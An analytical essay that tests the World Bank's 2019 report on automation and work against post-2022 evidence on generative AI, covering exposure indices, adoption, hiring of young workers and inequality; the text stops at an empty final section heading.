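# Simeon Djankov's 2019 World Development Report on automation, judged after generative AI

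## What the 2019 report predicted, and on what reasoning

The World Development Report is the World Bank's main annual research publication. Each edition reviews the academic work on one question in economic development, adds new data and advises governments. The 2019 edition, *The Changing Nature of Work* (the 2019 report), appeared in October 2018. It examined how machines and digital technology affect employment, especially in poorer countries, and its main conclusion was that the fear of mass job loss to machines was on balance unfounded.

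In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes prose and computer code on request. The World Bank has since returned to the subject of automation in its World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2026 report). The 2019 report's argument has several parts, and some can be right even if others are wrong.

Simeon Djankov, an economist and former deputy prime minister of Bulgaria, directed the 2019 report with Federica Saliola of the World Bank. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Simeon Djankov*, he was principal author of the 2002 edition and created *Doing Business*, the Bank's annual report on business regulation. The overview booklet, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* (2019), lists thirteen more people in the core team, so "Djankov's report" is shorthand for a group's work. But he also made the argument under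 his own name in a journal article and an interview, which show which parts he emphasized.

The group worked in the open, which was new for the series. According to the launch post on the World Bank's blog, *The World Development Report 2019, The Changing Nature of Work*, the Bank put the draft online while it was still being written and received thousands of comments from officials, academics and activists over seven months.

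### Automation against innovation

The argument starts from tasks, the individual pieces of work that make up a job. A routine task, such as entering an invoice, follows rules so explicit that someone could write them down as instructions for a machine (the 2019 report also uses the word "codifiable"). Calming an angry customer is a nonroutine task.

Automation and innovation then push demand for labor in opposite directions. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, calls the pair "the other 'AI'". Automation means that firms replace labor with machines in production, which lowers demand for labor. Economists call this the displacement effect. Innovation, as the team used the word, means growth in the number of sectors, tasks and products, which raises demand for labor. Economists call this task creation or the reinstatement effect.

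Chapter 1 puts the two forces into a simple model, which the team credited to a 2018 paper by the economist Edward Glaeser. The sectors of an economy lie along a line, from the easiest to automate on the left to the hardest on the right. The line also runs roughly from low-skill and middle-skill jobs to high-skill ones, as the VoxEU column notes. Machines have already taken over every sector to the left of some point. As technology gets cheaper, that point moves right, and people in the sectors it passes lose their work. Innovation adds new sectors at the right end, which hire people. Human employment is made up of the jobs in the sectors between that point and the right end.

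A simplified formula makes the logic plain. Suppose every sector has the same number of jobs, *e*. Let *n* be the number of sectors that exist and *a* the number that machines have taken over. Then

employment = *e* × (*n* − *a*)

and the total rises when *n* grows faster than *a*, and falls when *a* grows faster than *n*.

In an invented example, a country has 1,000 jobs, split equally among ten sectors. Over ten years, machines take over the two most automatable sectors, eliminating 200 jobs. If innovation creates three new sectors of the same size in that time, the country ends up with 1,100 jobs, a net gain of 100. If it creates only one, the country ends up with 900, a net loss of 100. Machines displace the same number of workers in both cases, so displacement alone doesn't determine whether total employment rises or falls.

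Displaced workers can stay jobless even when total employment rises. The 200 people who lost their jobs worked at the low-skill end of the line, and the 300 new jobs are at the high-skill end. If only half of the displaced workers can learn the new work, 100 of them stay jobless, and employers fill the other 200 jobs with other people, such as school-leavers. Human capital is the health, knowledge and skills that make a person productive. In the model, it largely determines who can take the jobs but has little effect on how many there are at any moment.

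Automation also depends on price, because firms won't give a task to a machine if people do it for less. The World Bank overview applies this condition to emerging economies in particular, where whether firms automate or move production elsewhere depends on whether labor stays cheap relative to capital. Much of the later disagreement is about adoption, meaning what firms actually use machines for, as distinct from what the machines could do.

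### Where the optimism came from

The model is equally consistent with a future of plenty and a future of mass unemployment. The overview acknowledges that "the pace of innovation will determine" whether new sectors and tasks make up for the decline of the old ones, but the model contains no estimate of that pace.

The picture also assumes that new sectors appear at the right-hand end, where machines cannot do the work. If machines could do the new work as soon as it appeared, *n* and *a* would rise together and employment would not grow, however much innovation there was. In 2018 that was far-fetched, and the team had no particular reason to dwell on it.

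The team concluded that the threat to jobs was "exaggerated". The deciding reason was historical: incomes and life expectancy had risen despite repeated warnings of this kind. The overview opens with Karl Marx on machines as a competitor to the worker and with John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1930 of widespread unemployment from technology. Keynes also predicted that within a hundred years three hours of work a day would be enough. The world was still far from that, according to a blog post from the drafting period (World Bank 2018).

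The figures behind this lesson are mostly about industry. According to the World Bank overview, between 1991 and 2017 the share of workers in industry stayed at around 10 percent in low-income countries and around 23 percent in upper-middle-income ones, and rose from 16 to 19 percent in lower-middle-income ones. In Vietnam it rose from 9 to 25 percent. East Asia gained more industrial jobs than rich countries lost.

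These figures are weaker evidence on automation than they look. When a factory moves from Portugal to Vietnam, one country loses jobs and the other gains them, and the global total can hold up without showing whether machines destroy more work than they create. The figures do rule out the claim that robots had already emptied the world's factories by 2017.

In his article Djankov added a comparison of countries. Germany, South Korea and Singapore had the most robots per worker in 2018, and all three had high employment. That shows robots and jobs can coexist. It cannot show how many jobs there would have been without the robots, and three rich economies with skilled workers may well have high employment for other reasons. (Singapore, incidentally, is also on the overview's list of countries where industry's share of employment has fallen by 10 percent or more since 1991. People there moved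 into services, which is more or less what the model would lead one to expect.)

The article also gives examples of innovation creating work. In China, the number of Taobao Villages, clusters of small rural traders who sell through Alibaba's online marketplace, grew from three in 2009 to 2,118 in 2017. Bangladesh had more than 650,000 online freelancers. Djankov also cited an estimate that technology had added more than 23 million jobs in Europe between 1999 and 2016.

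His evidence that workers had shifted toward nonroutine work is perhaps more telling than the factory figures, because it concerns the kind of work people do, while the factory figures mainly track where it is done. In advanced economies, occupations heavy in nonroutine thinking and social skills grew from 33 percent of jobs in 2001 to 41 percent by the time he wrote. In emerging economies, their share grew more slowly, from 19 percent to 23. But all of this is an argument from precedent, so it holds only to the extent that the next machine resembles the previous ones.

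### Why the team gave no number

In 2018 the public debate about automation centered on estimates of the share of jobs "at risk." The estimates collected in Chapter 1 varied too widely for governments to plan with, ranging from 2 to 41 percent for Bolivia and from 6 to 55 percent for Japan.

The team's deeper objection was that a count of jobs at risk captures only the replacement of workers. Robots replace workers in some sectors and make them more productive in others, and in still others technology creates demand for new goods and services. In the model's terms, the count estimates how far *a* might move, but it leaves out *n* and whether firms will find the machines worth buying. The overview concludes that these differing effects make predictions of job loss from technology "basically useless".

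That is a fair criticism, but if nobody can predict the losses, nobody can predict that the gains will exceed them either. The 2019 report therefore argues only that past evidence gives no good reason to expect mass unemployment, and that anyone who does expect it has to explain why this time is different. This is a more modest claim than a forecast of job growth.

### Djankov's chain of inference

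Djankov went a step further in November 2018, in an interview with Khosla (2018), an editor at the journal *SAIS Perspectives*. The team, he said, had started out with four popular beliefs that it expected its data to confirm, and the data confirmed none of them. These were that technology was spreading faster than before, that robots would leave people without work, that income inequality was rising, and that short-term "gig" work was taking over a large part of the labor market in rich countries. (On gig work he put the actual share at under half a percent of the workforce, even in the United States and Germany.)

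He presented the first three as a chain of reasoning. Firms and people were adopting the new technology no faster than earlier generations had adopted theirs, and it had not yet brought very significant productivity gains anywhere. Much higher unemployment would require much faster adoption. So unemployment would not rise any faster than it used to, and inequality therefore could not be "so dramatically different" either.

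The claim about adoption is an observation, and such observations go out of date. Drawing a conclusion about unemployment from it also requires assuming that each round of adoption displaces about as many workers as it used to. A technology could spread between firms at the old speed and still take over far more of the work in each one. Djankov came close to granting this when he told Khosla that the scale of the effect on particular sectors mattered, not the pace of adoption.

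The step to inequality looks weakest. Machines can hold down wages or raise their owners' profits without putting anybody out of work, so income inequality can grow while unemployment stays flat. Djankov did have data on inequality, which fell or did not change in 37 of 41 emerging economies between 2007 and 2015, according to the World Bank overview. That data directly supports the conclusion for those countries and years, but it does not make the inference valid. He also conceded in the interview that standard measures of income inequality leave out wealth, much of which the very rich hide in tax havens.

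Djankov's calm about the speed of change is slightly at odds with the statements of Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president at the time. In the World Bank's press release *Jobs of the future require more investment in people* (2018), Kim said that the nature of work was "changing rapidly", and in his foreword he wrote that innovation would continue to accelerate. Both men could be right, since inventions can arrive faster without firms adopting them any faster. But someone who read only the foreword would have expected faster disruption than Djankov did.

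Djankov gave the interview four years before ChatGPT, and it would be a mistake to read it as his opinion of generative AI.

### The report's own warnings

The 2019 report gave a better outlook for the world as a whole than for some regions. By Djankov's figures, the world was adding thirty to forty million jobs a year, and the vast majority went to East Asian countries such as Vietnam, Laos and Indonesia. Development economists had long expected factory work to move to India, Egypt or Nigeria as East Asia grew richer. The team found no sign of this shift, which Djankov told Khosla was "the most troubling finding" of the study. Chapter 1 warns that Africa may never industrialize on a mass scale.

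The 2019 report also concedes that retraining is costly and often impossible, which is a problem for its argument because displaced workers have to move into new work. For most workers in poor countries, automation was a smaller problem than informal work, meaning work without a contract, social insurance or legal protection. About two-thirds of the labor force in emerging economies worked informally. In Peru the share had stayed at about 75 percent for thirty years, despite growth and reform. The World Bank overview calls informality, together with the lack of social protection (cash assistance and insurance against loss of income, illness and old age), the most pressing concern for emerging economies.

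Taken apart in this way, the 2019 report comes down to five claims that evidence since 2022 can test:

1. Routine tasks are the ones at risk. Machines take over work whose rules someone can write down, while complex problem-solving and dealing with people stay largely human.
2. Adoption is slow. New technology spreads no faster than earlier technology did, so workers and governments have time to adjust.
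3. New work offsets lost work. Task creation has kept up with displacement in the past, and there is no good reason to expect it to stop.
4. Human capital shields workers. People with strong general skills can move to the work that machines leave or create.
5. Protection should not depend on a job. This one is advice and not a forecast, so the test is whether the reasons for it have grown stronger or weaker, and whether governments can carry it out.

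## Which jobs AI can do, and how the estimates are made

Computers used to need written rules, so routine tasks seemed to be the ones at risk of automation. Nobody can write out the rules for a striking poster or a persuasive letter, so the people who made them seemed safe. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code, doesn't need written rules. Developers train it on huge numbers of examples, and it reproduces the patterns in them. By late 2026, whether a person could do a task at a screen matters more than whether its rules can be written down.

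### The tasks that were supposed to be hard

The 2019 team listed designing, producing art, conducting research, managing teams, nursing and cleaning as hard to automate. The list was perhaps most clearly wrong about designing. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, keeps an index of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI. When it revised the index in 2025, it raised the score for web and multimedia developers, who are now in the highest exposure category. AI models could by then handle images, audio and video as well as text.

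The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) collects some experimental evidence on art and research. In a 2024 trial by Doshi and Hauser, writers with access to an AI tool produced work that was 6 to 7 percent more novel and useful. In a 2025 trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, access to leading AI models made people's forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. Both trials measured how much AI helps a person, which is a low standard for late 2026, when AI systems do long stretches of research and design work on their own.

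Managing teams is a mixed case. *Disruption without Dividend*, a joint ILO–World Bank paper (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), puts office managers among the occupations where AI could do some tasks but not others, because analysis and dealing with people are the core of the job.

Cleaning is still hard to automate because tasks like mopping a floor are manual, and Gmyrek and colleagues say generative AI has no direct potential to automate manual work. Nursing is only partly manual. Nurses wash and lift patients, but much of health care consists of judging symptoms and keeping records. The World Bank describes an Indian application that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough and correctly flagged nine in ten people.

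So the distinction between cognitive and physical tasks is now a better guide to what AI can do than the distinction between routine and nonroutine ones. Routine work is still at risk. Most of the thirteen occupations in the ILO index's highest category are clerical, including data entry clerks, typists and payroll clerks. In high-income countries, this category accounts for 9.6 percent of women's employment, nearly three times the share for men, according to UN News (2025). The 2019 team was right about routine office work but wrongly treated nonroutine thinking as safe.

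How serious that mistake was depends on what happens to people who do analytical work. The World Bank argued in its 2019 overview that automation raises the premium on high-order cognitive skills. Gmyrek and colleagues call nonroutine analytical tasks the primary targets of generative AI, but mostly for augmentation, where the worker keeps the job and produces more, so the premium could survive.

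The team also deserves credit for naming financial analysts and lawyers as vulnerable, contrary to its own general rule. Financial analysts now score 0.62 out of 1 on the ILO index, slightly above payroll clerks at 0.61, and legal workers are also among the exposed groups.

### How an exposure estimate is built

To estimate which jobs AI can do, researchers start from an official classification of occupations that lists the tasks in each one. They score every task from 0 (AI cannot do it) to 1 (AI can do it with no person involved). They then combine the scores for each occupation, sort occupations into categories using cut-off values, and count how many people in a country work in each category.

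Take accounting and bookkeeping clerks, and suppose for simplicity that they have four tasks, with scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.71. The average is

(0.55 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.71) / 4 = 0.64

The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, is about 0.07. (The four task scores are invented, but the average and the standard deviation match the occupation's actual values in the ILO index.)

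The index has four levels of exposure, called gradients. To reach gradient 4, the highest, an occupation needs an average of at least 0.6, and the average minus the standard deviation must be at least 0.5. The clerks qualify because their average is 0.64 and the difference is 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57. AI could take over most of their work, and no task stands out as safe.

An invented office job with task scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. It falls in gradient 2, which covers jobs that average from 0.4 up to 0.5 and have some tasks that score well above that. AI could do half of the work but little of the rest, so the job still needs a person. Gmyrek and colleagues interpret gradients 1 and 2 as augmentation potential, and gradients 3 and 4 as automation potential.

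Some evidence supports looking at how exposure varies across a job's tasks as well as at the average. Hampole and colleagues (2025), cited in the ILO–World Bank paper, found in American data that demand for labor falls as the average exposure of a job's tasks rises, and grows as exposure becomes more uneven across them.

The last step is to weight each job by its share of employment. In a hypothetical poor country where 20 of every 1,000 workers are clerks like these, 150 have the mixed office job and the rest do manual work, the automation potential is 2 percent and the augmentation potential is 15 percent. In a rich country with 140 clerks and 170 people in the mixed job, the figures are 14 and 17 percent. The standard version of the index uses the same task scores for every country, so its results differ between countries only because the mix of jobs does.

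### Different ways of scoring

The older and more famous method rates whole occupations rather than tasks. Frey and Osborne, at the University of Oxford, had experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate the probability of automation for every other occupation. The method covers all machines, including robots. It counts everybody in an occupation with a probability above 0.7 as "at risk", including people who mostly do work a machine can't do. Such choices help explain why the estimates available in 2018 varied so widely.

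The World Bank compares three newer measures that deal specifically with AI. Felten and colleagues (2023) start from the abilities that an occupation requires and match them to ten areas of AI, such as image recognition. Their measure shows how much a job's demands overlap with what AI is good at, but not whether AI could finish any particular piece of work. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had both people and an AI model score each task on whether a language model could help get it done as well as a person would, in less than half the time. The ILO index measures how far AI could automate each task. It draws on a Polish classification with nearly 30,000 tasks, while the other two use an American database.

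The three measures rank occupations by exposure in fairly similar ways. The correlation between the Felten measure for language models and the current ILO index is 0.78, and between the human-scored Eloundou measure and the ILO index it is 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). But two measures can rank occupations in the same order and still produce different counts of exposed occupations. A correlation is also weaker evidence of accuracy when the measures share a basic design, since they may share its errors.

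### Why 40 percent and 4.5 percent do not conflict

The choice of measure and cut-off matters a great deal once the results reach the headlines. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide. The 2026 report finds that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. The figures are percentages of employment:

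| Estimate | What it counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2024 | All exposure to AI | about 60 (advanced economies) | 26 (low-income) | almost 40 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, March 2026 | All exposure to generative AI | about 32 (high-income) | about 15 (low-income) | about 25 |
| World Bank, 2026 | Automation potential only | 14.2 (high-income) | 4.5 (low- and middle-income) | not given |

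The 40 percent and 4.5 percent figures differ mostly because they count different jobs. The IMF's 40 percent covers all exposed jobs, including those where AI would mainly help workers, and it includes rich countries. The 4.5 percent excludes both. The World Bank estimates that AI could augment another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, which brings total exposure there to 20.7 percent, much closer to the IMF's numbers for poorer countries.

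The rest of the gap comes from how exposure is measured. The IMF built on the Felten approach, which covers more kinds of AI, and counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median occupation. About half of all occupations meet that test, however capable AI is. The ILO index uses fixed cut-offs. For rich countries, the IMF puts exposure at 60 percent and the ILO at 32 percent, though neither figure is a forecast of job losses. The difference suggests how much the estimates depend on the researchers' choices.

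The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016: Digital Dividends* estimated that about two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could technically be automated, a larger share than in rich countries, although low wages and slow adoption would delay the effect. Ten years later, the estimate is 4.5 percent, and rich countries are now more exposed than developing ones.

The drop from two-thirds to 4.5 percent is mainly due to the two estimates measuring different things. The 2016 estimate used the Oxford probabilities, which cover all kinds of machines, and many people in poor countries do manual and routine work that a machine might in principle do. The 2026 estimate covers only generative AI, which works on text, images and code, and few people in poor countries do that for a living. The drop is therefore not evidence that robots have become less of a threat to a garment worker in Bangladesh.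 It does make the 2019 team's distrust of single headline numbers look sensible.

### Lower exposure, less protection

Gmyrek and colleagues cover 135 countries, which have about two-thirds of the world's workers but don't include China. Exposure is 30 percent or more in the United States and France, and 10 percent or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. The difference is mostly in automation potential, because augmentation potential varies much less with income. On paper, a university graduate such as a bank employee does roughly the same kind of work in Dakar as in Lyon, and total exposure among graduates is similar everywhere, at 32.5 percent in low-income countries and 37.7 percent in high-income ones.

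A study using skills surveys from 46 countries found that people in poorer countries do fewer nonroutine analytical tasks than people in richer ones, even in the same occupation. Adjusting for this moved Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka well down the exposure ranking and moved Japan and Singapore up. The study concluded that standard indices probably overstate exposure in poorer countries. I trust the direction of that correction more than its size, because the surveys in developing countries date from 2012 to 2016, and the researchers had to predict much of the task content there from answers about computer use.

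Poorer countries are also less able to benefit from AI. In the roughly 50 countries with usable data on internet access, AI could augment 442 million jobs, but about 67 million of the workers in those jobs have no internet connection. In Mali, 12 percent of workers have jobs exposed to AI, but only a tenth of them are online. The few people in poor countries whose jobs AI could automate tend to be office workers who are already online. Gmyrek and colleagues infer that these countries may feel the disruption before they see the benefits.

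### What the scores leave out

Scoring a task takes judgment, and people disagree. For the ILO index, 1,640 Polish workers, half of whom had never used generative AI, scored a sample of tasks from their own broad occupational group. They gave welding 0.43. A panel of labor-market experts sensibly reasoned that a chatbot cannot hold a torch and gave it 0.05, which became the final score. Researchers then used language models to weigh the workers' scores against the experts' and to score the thousands of tasks that nobody had reviewed, so the index relies partly on AI to rate its own abilities.

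The average score across occupations fell from 0.30 in the 2023 version to 0.29 in the 2025 version, although AI improved greatly in those two years. The researchers had decided that some of their earlier scores were too optimistic, such as the 0.9 they gave to tasks like taking meeting notes or scheduling appointments. Changes in the index can therefore reflect the researchers' revised judgments as well as advances in technology.

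The scores also become outdated. The ILO–World Bank estimates use the 2025 index, which describes AI at the start of that year. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, have improved a lot since then. A new round of scoring would probably raise the figures for cognitive work, though nobody knows by how much.

A less obvious problem is that the index counts each task in an occupation equally, whether it takes most of the week or ten minutes. If bookkeeping clerks spent nearly all their time on the task with the lowest score, their real exposure would be closer to 0.55 than to 0.64, and they would fall out of the highest category.

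Augmentation potential does not guarantee anyone's job either. If AI lets one office manager do the work of two, an employer with two may keep only one, unless demand for the work grows. The scores also miss any new work that AI brings because, like the older counts of jobs at risk, they cover only tasks that exist today.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI will be able to do physical work. The World Bank warns that as robots become "smart" and able to do complex tasks, cheap labor could become less of a competitive advantage. Today's low exposure figures for poor countries depend on AI remaining unable to do manual work. If capable robots became cheap, the countries that now look safest would have the most jobs reclassified as exposed.

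## How fast AI has spread, and what has happened to jobs

A job's exposure to AI doesn't affect the worker until somebody starts using AI there. The 2019 team expected that to take a long time, and their report called the absorption of technology "painstakingly slow". That has turned out to be a poor description of how quickly people try a new tool.

According to the 2026 report, poorer countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich countries began using it. The lag was about 40 years for electricity, 20 years for computers and the internet, and months for ChatGPT. At launch, more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries together accounted for half.

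The comparison makes AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is. A mill owner had to buy, house and fuel a steam engine, while anyone with a connected phone can try a chatbot in a minute. Middle-income countries also have about three-quarters of the world's people, so they can supply half the traffic even if the average person there rarely uses AI. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with roughly 5 to 6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in the poorest group. These figures cover only people who are already online, so the gap between whole populations is wider.

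In the World Bank's baseline scenario, AI use in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold over ten years, but the gap with rich countries in the share of people using it still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. The Bank assumes that AI will spread roughly as the internet did, which may be too pessimistic if cheap voice services on basic phones become widely used.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), brings together the American surveys of AI use. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20 percent of firms use AI. In a household survey, over 40 percent of workers say they use it at work, and more than half of the clients of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, pay for it. These figures differ partly because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, so counting workers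 gives a higher figure than counting firms, and partly because Ramp's clients include unusually many technology companies.

Most of these firms use AI in one or two departments, or occasionally across several, and few have rebuilt their work around it. Earlier technologies were also slow to produce results. Factories had to redesign their floors before they benefited from electric power, and American firms spent the 1980s buying computers whose economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s. So the 2019 report was right about how slowly organizations change and about the poorest countries, where hardly anyone uses AI yet. Its claim is wrong for individual users, especially in middle-income countries, which no longer get decades of warning.

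### Where employers have cut hiring

If low adoption protects jobs, displacement should be weaker where people use AI less, and so far it is. Huang and colleagues (2026), whose work the 2026 report draws on, tracked online job postings in 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT came out, postings for jobs in which AI can easily replace people fell substantially in high-income countries. In the other countries they fell much less, and the fall was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could explain it.

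The World Bank attributes the difference to low adoption. That is plausible, but poorer countries also have fewer jobs of the kind AI can do, which would produce the same pattern. The average hides some sharp local effects. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed and easiest to replace. Across South Asian firms as a whole, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with only 1.6 percent fewer postings. The slowdown was sharper at local branches of multinationals, which can easily move work between countries, than at purely local firms.

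Chinese job postings from 2018 to 2024 show a similar pattern. Demand fell most for entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers, particularly in the larger and richer cities.

Fewer job advertisements don't always mean fewer jobs, since firms also fill posts through personal contacts. Hardly anyone advertises informal work online, so these studies miss most work in poor countries. But the jobs they do cover, though few, are important to these economies. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as exporters of services. Youth unemployment exceeds 25 percent in some countries in their region, and much of it is among the educated. A 20 percent drop in office vacancies would do harm there, even if it barely changed national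 employment.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on who loses out comes from American payrolls. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford tracked employment by age and occupation in the records of ADP, a payroll company. After ChatGPT's release, employment fell among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, but held steady or grew among older people in the same occupations.

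The decline does not seem to come just from technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping. Chandar (2025) explains in *AI and Labor Markets* that the team got very similar results after leaving out the technology sector, computer jobs and jobs that people can do from home. The team also compared jobs within the same firm at the same time, which excludes losses shared by every kind of job. For example, it would exclude a bank's 10 percent cut to its youngest staff in every kind of job, perhaps made because borrowing had become expensive. The extra loss in exposed jobs was 13 percent. The decline showed up where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

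Chandar grants that none of this evidence comes from an experiment. Interest rates could still explain the decline if they hit exposed occupations harder than others inside the same firm. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and SIEPR cites two papers that place the start of the hiring decline between those two events. When Brynjolfsson's team added more controls, the fall among beginners became notable only in 2024. That timing weakens the case for a sudden change at ChatGPT's launch, but it makes AI a more believable cause of the later decline, because by then the models were far better and more firms used them.

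Yet unemployment has risen no faster among the most exposed workers. SIEPR sorts American workers into five groups by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Between 2022 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. Taken alone, this looks like an ordinary weak labor market.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. If a software company stops hiring beginners, the unemployment rate for software developers may not change. The beginners are counted instead in the rate for recent graduates, which reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. People under 26 are also a small part of most occupations, so job growth among older workers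 can hide job losses among younger ones.

Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not. Hosseini and Lichtinger found large differences in the United States. The contrast is hard to explain because the two countries have different labor-market institutions and the studies also measured adoption differently. The Danish study relied on whether workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI, which an employer may do without handing much work over to it. The American study inferred adoption from the text of job postings, and its adopting firms differed somewhat from the others even before they adopted AI.

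Selection can also make AI appear to increase employment. Among Ramp's clients, firms that bought AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. AI may have helped them grow, but firms that are already growing are also more likely to buy new software.

The 2019 report noted that robots in Germany had reduced the hiring of young workers, a precedent for the entry-level results. Firms can shrink an occupation without dismissing anybody, by leaving posts empty when people quit or retire. People who already have jobs then keep them, while those looking for their first job find fewer openings. The report's observation was right, but it based its reassurance on total employment, where this kind of loss is hardest to see.

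### The 23 million European jobs

Djankov's figure of more than 23 million jobs that technology added in Europe between 1999 and 2016 was the most concrete evidence that new work makes up for lost work, but it appears to be a mistake. A VoxEU column attributes the figure to *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2016), but that paper covers 1999 to 2010 and estimates that technology added at most 11.6 million jobs, almost half of Europe's employment growth in those years. The 2019 version of the paper gives total employment growth over the period as 23 million. Most likely, somebody mistook total job growth for the growth due to technology.

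The underlying study is still useful, because it shows what has to happen for new work to offset the old. It covers 238 regions in 27 countries. In its model, computers become cheaper and firms use them to replace people in routine tasks (the substitution effect). Cheaper production then lowers prices, so customers buy more and firms need more staff (the product demand effect). Some of the extra income goes to local restaurants, shops, schools and clinics, which hire as well (the spillover effect). The 2019 version estimates each effect in millions of jobs:

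| Effect | Owners of the machines spend their profits locally | Owners spend nothing in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | −6.03 | −6.03 |
| Product demand | +9.08 | +9.08 |
| Spillover | +16.59 | +9.15 |
| Net change in employment | +19.64 | +12.20 |

The corrected numbers show that displacement occurred but other effects outweighed it, and to that extent they support the 2019 report, but they are very uncertain. The plausible range for the net change in the right-hand column runs from a loss of 6 million jobs to a gain of 75 million. The corresponding estimate in the 2016 version was a gain of only 1.9 million, so the result depends heavily on how Gregory and colleagues set up the model.

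AI may invalidate two of its assumptions. One is that restaurants, schools and clinics use only labor to provide their services, so money spent there always means hiring people. Computers in the 2000s could not mark an essay or answer a patient's questions. The other assumption is about where the profits go. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a country like Kenya, which buys its AI from abroad, is closer to the right-hand column than the left.

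### New work from AI

The new jobs that AI has created are so far mostly in rich countries. Employers began asking for AI skills much more often after 2023. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs that required them was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones, but even in high-income countries it was only around 1 percent. In low- and middle-income countries, software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40 percent of jobs requiring AI skills in 2024. Some of the jobs that require AI skills are not new, because employers have only added those skills to the description of an existing job.

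Making the equipment for AI probably employs a wider range of people. Goods such as chips, electronics and parts for data centers grew from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of those exports, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Four of these five countries are in East Asia, which largely repeats the pattern that troubled Djankov in 2018, when new factory jobs went almost entirely to East Asia.

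A more encouraging chart in the 2026 report shows that in developing countries, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment between 2012 and 2023, while the share in the least exposed sectors fell. The chart mostly reflects people leaving farms for office and other service jobs, a shift that began long before generative AI. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of the period. The chart is evidence of where developing countries were heading when generative AI arrived, and of how much they stand to lose if office work stops growing.

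The firms that the World Bank surveyed in the United States and six developing countries expect AI to increase their own workforces by 6 or 7 percent on average over three years. They can't all meet these expectations if part of the growth comes from taking each other's customers. In the American Census survey, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has had any effect on employment so far, and as many report gains as losses.

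### What became of the 2019 report's examples

The 2019 report used two Adidas "speed factories", highly automated shoe plants in Germany and the United States, to illustrate how robots might bring production back to rich countries. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia. Robots did not end Asia's advantage in this case, and that outcome fits the report's general argument better than the original example did.

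Andela trained African programmers to work for foreign companies. In September 2019 it laid off about 400 junior developers because its clients wanted more experienced people. This was three years before ChatGPT, so AI was not the cause. The American payroll data suggest that AI has since made the same problem worse by weakening demand for beginners in particular. Demand for programmers in general has held up better. In the year to mid-2026, American job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations.

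The World Bank already sees AI affecting businesses such as call centers, which employ many people in the Philippines. In one trial, an AI assistant raised the output of support agents by 15 percent. With that gain, a center handling the same number of calls would need about 13 percent fewer agents, but it could keep them all if it won 15 percent more business. Research on outsourcing has not settled which happens more often. Some studies find that AI increases the services rich countries buy from poorer ones, and others find no measurable effect.

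Several other studies find losses on online freelance platforms, where Bangladesh's freelancers earn their living. Djankov had cited these freelancers as an example of technology creating work, and of his examples they now look the most vulnerable.

### From adoption to unemployment to inequality

In his interview with Khosla, Djankov argued that because adoption was slow, unemployment would stay steady, and so would inequality. Individuals have since adopted AI quickly, yet by mid-2026 mass unemployment had not followed, at least in the United States. This is consistent with his reasoning, since he held that mass unemployment requires fast adoption, not that fast adoption must cause it. But he can no longer offer slow adoption as the reason to stay calm. Perhaps the reason now is that most firms still use AI only shallowly, and that could change within a few years.

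The step from unemployment to inequality has held up worst. Early research on the European Union links each doubling of a region's AI innovation to a fall of 0.20 to 0.53 percentage points in the share of income that goes to workers, from an average of 52 percent. For high- and medium-skill workers, the fall came mainly through lower wages. In January 2024 the IMF projected that AI would probably worsen overall inequality in most scenarios, partly through two mechanisms that don't require job losses: workers who can make good use of AI would pull ahead of the rest, and the owners of capital would earn more.

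Djankov was also talking only about inequality within countries. He told Khosla that it had risen in just a handful of the 110 or so countries with data, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality. The World Bank now sees a high probability that AI will widen the gap between countries, because rich ones are adopting it much faster. Gini coefficients calculated separately for each country don't measure that gap.

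## Whether the advice on skills and social protection still holds

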